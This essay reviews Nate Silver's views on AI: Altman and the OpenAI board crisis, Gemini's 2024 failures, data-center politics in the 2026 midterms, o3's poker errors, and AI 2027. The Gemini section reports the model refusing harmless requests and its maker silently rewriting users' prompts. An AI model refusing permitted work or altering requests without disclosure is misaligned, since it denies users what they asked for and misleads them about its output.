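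Silver nevertheless trusts Altman more than Bankman-Fried. He liked Altman's remark about valuing friends and family far above strangers, which no strict utilitarian would make. He also finds Altman's tweets a little too candid for the head of such a large company, and he disagrees with people on the left who think everything Altman says about AI is self-serving. But he told Confino that Altman is "very much in that troll camp" and gave the reported request for $7 trillion to build AI chips as an example. These views are hard to reconcile, because if Altman says outlandish things to get a reaction, it's hard to tell how candid he is.

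Wiblin offered two further differences. Bankman-Fried hid the gamble from the people whose money he was using, while Altman has said publicly that AI could kill everyone, so governments can step in if they think the risk is too high. And FTX's depositors had no share in the winnings, while everyone stands to gain if AI goes well. Silver agreed that Altman has been more open about the risk.

On November 17, 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest backer. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. Some of those directors had ties to effective altruism, so many people called the firing an "EA coup."

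Silver told Wiblin that this label was somewhat wrong and that the real story was a more banal one of poor transparency and internal struggles. Later evidence mostly supports him. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, though it also found that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In 2025 the journalists Keach Hagey and Karen Hao each published a book on the company. According to *Book review*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, both books support the board's claim that Altman made real oversight impossible. Hao describes him gradually obscuring the directors' view so that they could never check him.

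This weakens the contrast with Bankman-Fried. Altman was open about the general danger of AI, which is easy to admit, but by these accounts he was not open with the directors whose job was to supervise him. Silver had also suggested that a lab's engineers have a silent vote because they can quit. In November 2023, OpenAI's engineers used that power to bring Altman back, when a pending share sale gave many of them a financial reason to want the company intact.

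Mowshowitz complains that the history of OpenAI in *On the Edge* amounts to Silver "essentially buying Altman's party line." That seems unfair to Silver's view of the board crisis, since his explanation to Wiblin is close to what the directors said. The criticism fits Silver's view of Altman's character better. Silver had talked to Altman at a relaxed moment and come away liking him, and the two most detailed accounts of how Altman dealt with his board appeared after the book. But Mowshowitz was already unconvinced in 2024, so the skeptical case was available at the time.

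### Gemini and whose values an AI should follow

Silver was much harsher about Google. In February 2024, users found that its Gemini model put people of various races into pictures where they made no sense. The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024) describes a request for a German soldier of 1943 that produced African and Asian faces in Wehrmacht uniforms. Gemini would generate pictures of Lenin but not Hitler, and it refused requests for pictures of groups specified as white.

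Gemini's written answers were odd too. According to Jewish Business News' *Nate Silver Slams Google's Gemini for Failing to Say Hitler Was Worse* (2024), Gemini replied that there was "no right or wrong answer" when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Silver got the same result when he tried it. On February 25 he wrote on X that Google needed to shut down Gemini, which was "several months away from being ready for prime time." He also compared its politics to those of the median member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, which is well to the left of the country.

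His Silver Bulletin post made the argument at greater length. The New York Post's *Heads should roll over Gemini, therapy culture = sad kids* quotes its main charges. Silver called Gemini's results biased and inaccurate, and Google's explanations "pretty close to gaslighting." He objected most to Google changing the user's words without telling them, which made the output "misaligned with the user's original request." He wrote that this could reasonably count as promoting disinformation. He wanted Google to withdraw Gemini, account publicly for what had gone wrong, and replace or move staff if necessary.

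According to this argument, an AI should do what the user asked, not what its maker would have preferred. That goes too far as a general rule, because every AI company overrides some requests, such as those for help with weapons. The demand that companies tell users when they override a request is easier to defend.

Google had already stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on February 22. The next day, the executive in charge, Prabhakar Raghavan, explained that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to exclude cases where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. This plausibly explains the pictures of soldiers, but not the answer about Musk and Hitler, which was text. Townhall's *Google CEO Pledged to Use AI to Combat Trumpism* (2024) reports that Google's chief executive,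 Sundar Pichai, later apologized.

Some commentators were kinder to Google. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* points out that OpenAI had also edited image prompts to add diversity, and that there are legitimate reasons to do this in a product with a worldwide audience. A reader commenting on *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a LessWrong post, argued that Google was almost certain to get complaints whatever Gemini produced and had to choose which kind it preferred.

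Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought fear of criticism was the most charitable explanation for Google's behavior, but still found it shameful in a company that organizes the world's information. He noted that Gemini also wouldn't help promote meat or sell a goldfish. We can't tell from Gemini's answers alone whether Google's staff feared activists or agreed with them. Silver's word "disinformation" suggests that Google intended to mislead people. There is little evidence of that, though there is good evidence that Google rewrote prompts without telling people.

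Google also failed in a very different way from Bankman-Fried. Thompson describes the company as too timid, and Silver describes it as too political. Riverians make roughly the same criticisms of the Village, so a company that comes from the River can still pick up the Village's faults. Silver's book treats Google's 2017 firing of James Damore, an engineer who had criticized its diversity policies, as a sign that Silicon Valley was becoming less tolerant of unpopular opinions.

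### What reviewers made of the River and the Village

Reviewers disagreed about whether Silver's two groups are a good guide to these questions. ABC News carried a favorable *Book review*, which said Silver makes a compelling case that most people are too cautious. McCluskey recognized his own group in the book and called it at least 95 percent correct, but he advised against looking for a rigorous theory behind the two groups.

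Dave Karpf's *What Nate Silver Gets Wrong* introduces his critical review of *On the Edge* for Foreign Policy. He argues that the book celebrates the gambling economy and its winners and has no notion of systemic risk, the danger that many separate bets together bring down something everyone depends on. Publishers Weekly's review also found Silver too blithe about a society built on gambling. Silver's own figures give these criticisms some support. He reports that Americans lost about $130 billion in 2022 to casinos, online betting, unlicensed gambling and state lotteries, and that poor people buy a disproportionate share of lottery tickets.

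Karpf overstates the point, at least as a description of Silver's thinking. Silver told Wiblin that if governments bail out firms whose risky bets fail, some firms will almost inevitably learn to exploit the bailouts, which is a textbook systemic risk. The AI chapter is also about a bet that everyone could lose. Still, a gambler's expected-value calculation normally counts only the gambler's own winnings and losses. A lab that calculates the same way leaves out the harm to everyone else unless someone deliberately adds it.

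Mowshowitz is convinced that the Village and the River both exist but says they leave out most of the country. Donald Trump is obviously not in the Village, and though he has owned casinos and likes some kinds of risk, he doesn't think in probabilities. Most of his supporters hate the Village and find the River alien. Mowshowitz calls the Village's natural enemies the Wilderness, and everyone who just wants to get on with life the People. Another reviewer proposed the Fort, a right-wing counterpart to the Village, for figures such as Senator Ted Cruz and Justice Samuel Alito.

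Silver would accept much of this. He told Confino that the River and the Village are both small, "warring elites" competing mostly for influence. That description leaves out most of the people who would live with the result of the bet and most of the voters who could stop it, though it may be enough to cover who argues about AI in print.

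## AI as a political issue, and how Silver's forecasts have fared

In January 2025, Silver predicted in *It's time to come to grips with AI* that 2024 was probably the last US election in which AI would not be a major issue. He also gave his range for p(doom) in that post, much of which was a complaint about the left.

Silver sorts opinions on AI into a two-by-two grid, based on whether people think it will transform society and whether they think it is a good thing. Accelerationists say yes to both, while doomers expect a transformation that ends badly. Silver criticized people on the left who said no to both, because they dismissed AI as hype and so had little to say about what should happen if it worked. He described Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, probably the two best-known politicians on the American left, as silent on the subject.

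Silver thought this was a mistake even on a cautious forecast. He expected AI to reach at least a high 7 or low 8 on the Technological Richter Scale, somewhere between social media and the internet. In an August 2026 interview with Jasmine Sun, Silver said he also wrote the post because he thought the left was missing a chance to make its usual points about oligarchy and corporations. He guessed that nobody in Silicon Valley would claim AI would make people more equal. A left-winger could therefore believe AI is powerful and oppose it for that reason, without needing to worry about extinction.

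Some skeptics would say the grid is unfair to them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, so their view easily meets Silver's minimum for calling AI transformative. A yes-or-no question about whether AI is transformative can't distinguish an 8 from a 10 on Silver's scale.

O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders promote a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep everyone safe from it. His argument is a good reason to distrust the companies when they ask for money or light regulation, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will be powerful. That claim can benefit the companies and still be true, and some of the people who make it, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, want the companies to stop building AI.

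Some people did hold the view Silver was attacking. Bregman (2026), a Dutch historian popular on the left, writes in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that for years he believed the critics who called AI a con and "spicy autocomplete." When he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI, he thought they were wasting their talent. He has since changed his mind completely.

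### Why Silver expected a backlash

Silver returned to the politics of AI in early 2026 with *The singularity won't be gentle*, a reference to Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so quickly that nobody can foresee what comes next.) Altman's essay is reassuring about jobs because he expects people to find new things to do and to want, as they did after the Industrial Revolution.

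Silver replied that if AI had even a fraction of the expected effect on work and daily life, the political effects would be large and hard to predict. He gave three reasons to expect a backlash: Silicon Valley is bad at politics, the left had given AI so little attention that it would react more strongly once it noticed, and AI threatens writers, artists and other creative workers, who have more influence on public debate than most people who lose their jobs.

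One reader complained that Silver never said what the political effects would be, and asked whether he meant a new party system or another French Revolution. The criticism is fair, and the post is hard to score because almost any upheaval would fit. Another reader thought AI companies were overselling products whose progress had slowed. A third doubted that people would run out of work, because so many already earn a living from things that would have looked frivolous fifty years ago. That is close to Altman's view and may well be right in the long run, but voters can be very angry in the meantime.

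Silver often says that the Industrial Revolution coincided with the American and French Revolutions. The timing is looser than he suggests, because industry was only getting started in Britain in 1776 and had barely reached America.

### What people have against data centers

Much of the backlash in 2026 was about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Sun spent about ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan asking people why they hated data centers. She told Silver she had expected to hear about jobs and suspicious technology companies, but people were at least as angry with their local governments, which they thought had sold out to a corporation.

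Secrecy made this worse. Developers often considered several towns at once and had each sign a nondisclosure agreement. The towns couldn't compare offers, and farmers couldn't raise their prices because they didn't know who wanted the land. But when rumors started on Facebook, officials who had signed couldn't correct them. In Saline, Michigan, a township of fewer than 3,000 people, the part-time board voted 4–1 against a data center, but the township accepted it after the developer sued.

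Sun thought the most serious complaint was about electricity, because a large site can strain the grid enough to require new power plants. She thought the fears about water were overblown. By her rough estimate, one proposed site would use about as much water as the golf course next door, which nobody complained about. The sites do create jobs, but most are temporary. Construction employs 500 to several thousand people for two to six years, and running the site then takes perhaps 50.

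AI companies tend to call all this a public relations problem, but Silver thinks they have "an actual issue" because people are right to wonder whether a deal negotiated in secret benefits their town. Sun also hears people in the industry justify AI by expected value, accepting perhaps a 20 percent chance that everyone dies for a 50 percent chance that everyone lives forever. She said that most people wouldn't take that bet and that nobody is asking them.

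Silver said he doesn't even want the utopia in which no one has to work. He likes the present, where ChatGPT can find a bug in his model at two in the morning so he gets to bed sooner. If many people feel that way, the companies are overestimating the benefits as well as imposing the risk.

Readers of the interview offered simpler explanations. One thought people hate data centers because they are the visible part of a technology that is expected to take their jobs and benefit elites they already dislike. Another, from northeastern Pennsylvania, said a recent warehouse boom there had come with the same promises of jobs and tax revenue but had brought ugly buildings and truck traffic. Data centers look a lot like warehouses, so on this account some of the opposition has little to do with AI.

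The evidence here supports Silver's first reason for expecting a backlash well, because the industry plainly misjudged how its deals would look. It gives less support to his third reason, about creative workers. They may have made people more hostile to AI in general, but the resistance Sun found was in small towns, where people rarely mentioned the technology unless she asked.

### The midterms

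A week before the vote, Silver wasn't sure how big an issue AI was. According to Newsweek, he thought it might matter "more than people assume" and could be the biggest issue of 2028.

Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on November 3. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also covered other kinds of development. Most places that hold such votes already have a fight over a data center, so these results aren't a national sample. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed having one built nearby.

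It is less clear whether this decided anyone's vote for Congress. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted by Mills, said AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1 percent. In the CBS News exit polls, data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both can be true, because someone can care a lot about data centers and still care more about grocery prices. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, so only about three in ten could have named anything else.

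So Silver's prediction did well if a major issue is one that most voters take into account, but badly if it must be one that many voters put first. He never said which he meant. He may also have been thinking mainly of presidential elections, in which case 2028 will be the first test. He suggested checking whether Republican candidates did worse than expected where developers were building or proposing large data centers. That would be better evidence than asking voters what influenced them. Silver trusts issue polls less than election polls because no election shows whether an issue poll was right.

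Politicians acted as if the issue mattered. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause new construction until Congress passes real protections, according to the Rachel Carson Council's *Tell Congress to Pause Reckless AI Data Center Expansion*. Two weeks after the election, a group of current and incoming House Democrats also called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, argues that the issue could widen the party's appeal by bringing rural and urban communities together. On the other side, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman announced about $100 million in funding in 2025 and supported candidates from both parties.

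Silver was right that the left's silence wouldn't last, but it isn't clear that the left now shares his view of AI. The case for the moratorium rests largely on power grids, utility bills, water and fossil fuels, so even someone who thinks AI is a con can make it. One exception is Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, who surprised Sun by how worried he was about existential risk.

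In August, Silver and Sun both expected opposition to AI to end up on the left. That is only partly happening. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, urging his party to back a moratorium before it lost its majority. CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans didn't want one nearby either. At the panel that Mills covered, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said the parties' voters differed little in places that voted to restrict data centers.

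### The poker test

Silver's forecasts about what AI can do have a more uneven record. In May 2025 he asked o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, to simulate a hand of Texas hold 'em poker with randomly dealt cards and eight players, each with $5,000, a name and a backstory. He expected some mistakes but found them at almost every stage.

The chip counts were wrong before the betting began. Then Grace, supposedly a math professor, paid $625 more to stay in with an ace and a two of different suits, after three other players had shown strength. Silver thought even a terrible player would fold there. The five shared cards were two queens, two fours and a five. Kat's pair of nines gave her queens and nines, which should have won, but the model split the money between Grace and another player, who each had only queens and fours. It also gave Kat's losses as $650, although she had put in $1,150.

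Silver tried again with Deep Research, a slower and more expensive ChatGPT feature, and had it play eight hands. It did better but still lost track of the chips, and in one hand it hallucinated a flush draw. It also tended to bluff for huge amounts when its draws missed, a habit that good opponents would quickly exploit.

Oddly, o3 could answer the question it had got wrong. When Silver asked it separately whether the nines beat the ace and two, it said they did. He concluded that the models struggled when a task had many steps, and cited a calculation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, its chance of getting through 20 steps is

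0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent.

At 99 percent reliability per step, the overall success rate is about 82 percent. A small gain in reliability can therefore suddenly make a useless system useful.

A reader objected that Silver had asked for a story about poker, so o3 wrote one, with characters who did what suited the plot. The reader thought a fairer test would have the model play real opponents. That seems right, because Silver's prompt combined dealing, bookkeeping, fiction and strategy, so it can't show how well o3 would have played a single seat. Other researchers have tested models one decision at a time, on 11,000 situations chosen with trained players. Models at the time did poorly on that test too, but improved a lot after training on poker, as Silver guessed they would.

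Silver expected language models to master poker "eventually," a forecast that can't be scored because it has no deadline. His forecast of a patchy path to human-level AI, with miracles at some tasks and failures at others, is almost as hard to test. His 2025 description of the models' limits was more specific, and it went out of date in little more than a year. He wrote then that performance often fell "off a cliff" when he asked for more than two or three things at once. By August 2026 he was telling Sun about coding sessions that ran to hundreds of replies, and about OpenAI's Sol correctly running a series of regressions from a short prompt, though he still had to supervise closely.

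### Superforecasters and AI 2027

Silver gave a more definite forecast about his own profession. On Conversations with Tyler in July 2025, Tyler Cowen reminded him that a year earlier he had said AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match human superforecasters. Silver answered, "I think it's probably about right." Cowen expected it to take one or two years. The claim that superforecasters will outperform AI "for the next decade" comes from the show notes.

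Silver argued that forecasting is closer to poker than to a math contest because the situation keeps changing. He suspected that the labs' success at the Math Olympiad came partly from teaching to the test, or from answers hidden in the training data. Cowen's reply that superforecasters are just disciplined people with good methods, not Einsteins, was a good one even then.

Both forecasts are specific enough to score. Cowen's window runs from mid-2026 to mid-2027, while Silver's, counted from his original estimate in 2024, begins in 2034. Silver hedged by telling Cowen that the answer depended on how competitive the exercise was.

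His suspicion about mathematics looks weaker now. By August 2026 he and Sun were discussing AI's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous and previously unsolved problem in algebra, so the answer couldn't have been in the training data.

In the same conversation with Cowen, Silver said he had become less convinced that an intelligence explosion was coming. AI 2027, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, centers on such an explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. By November 2026, Silver was alarmed that the labs were racing toward an intelligence explosion.

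Silver, who has talked to the scenario's writers, thinks it gives too little weight to politics. He credits it for assuming that its fictional version of OpenAI becomes very unpopular. But he doesn't believe a country could lose most of its jobs to machines while its politics carried on roughly as before. He thinks either politics would stop being normal, perhaps to the point of revolution, or the scenario is politically impossible and something in the forecast must be wrong. He told Silver Bulletin's readers and Sun that he didn't know which.

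Sun answered that people in the industry find the opposition annoying but don't think it will stop them. A moratorium usually applies to new construction, so it would spare the data centers that companies are already building, and Canada and Australia have plenty of land. If computing power ran short, she expected the labs to ration what ordinary customers get and keep the best models for themselves. A pause in Texas did worry people in the industry a little, because they had assumed they could always build there.

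If AI 2027's timeline is off by only a year or two, a national moratorium passed in 2027 would come too late to change much, and neglecting politics would be a fairly small mistake. If the changes it predicts take ten or fifteen years, voters will have several more elections in which to slow them down.
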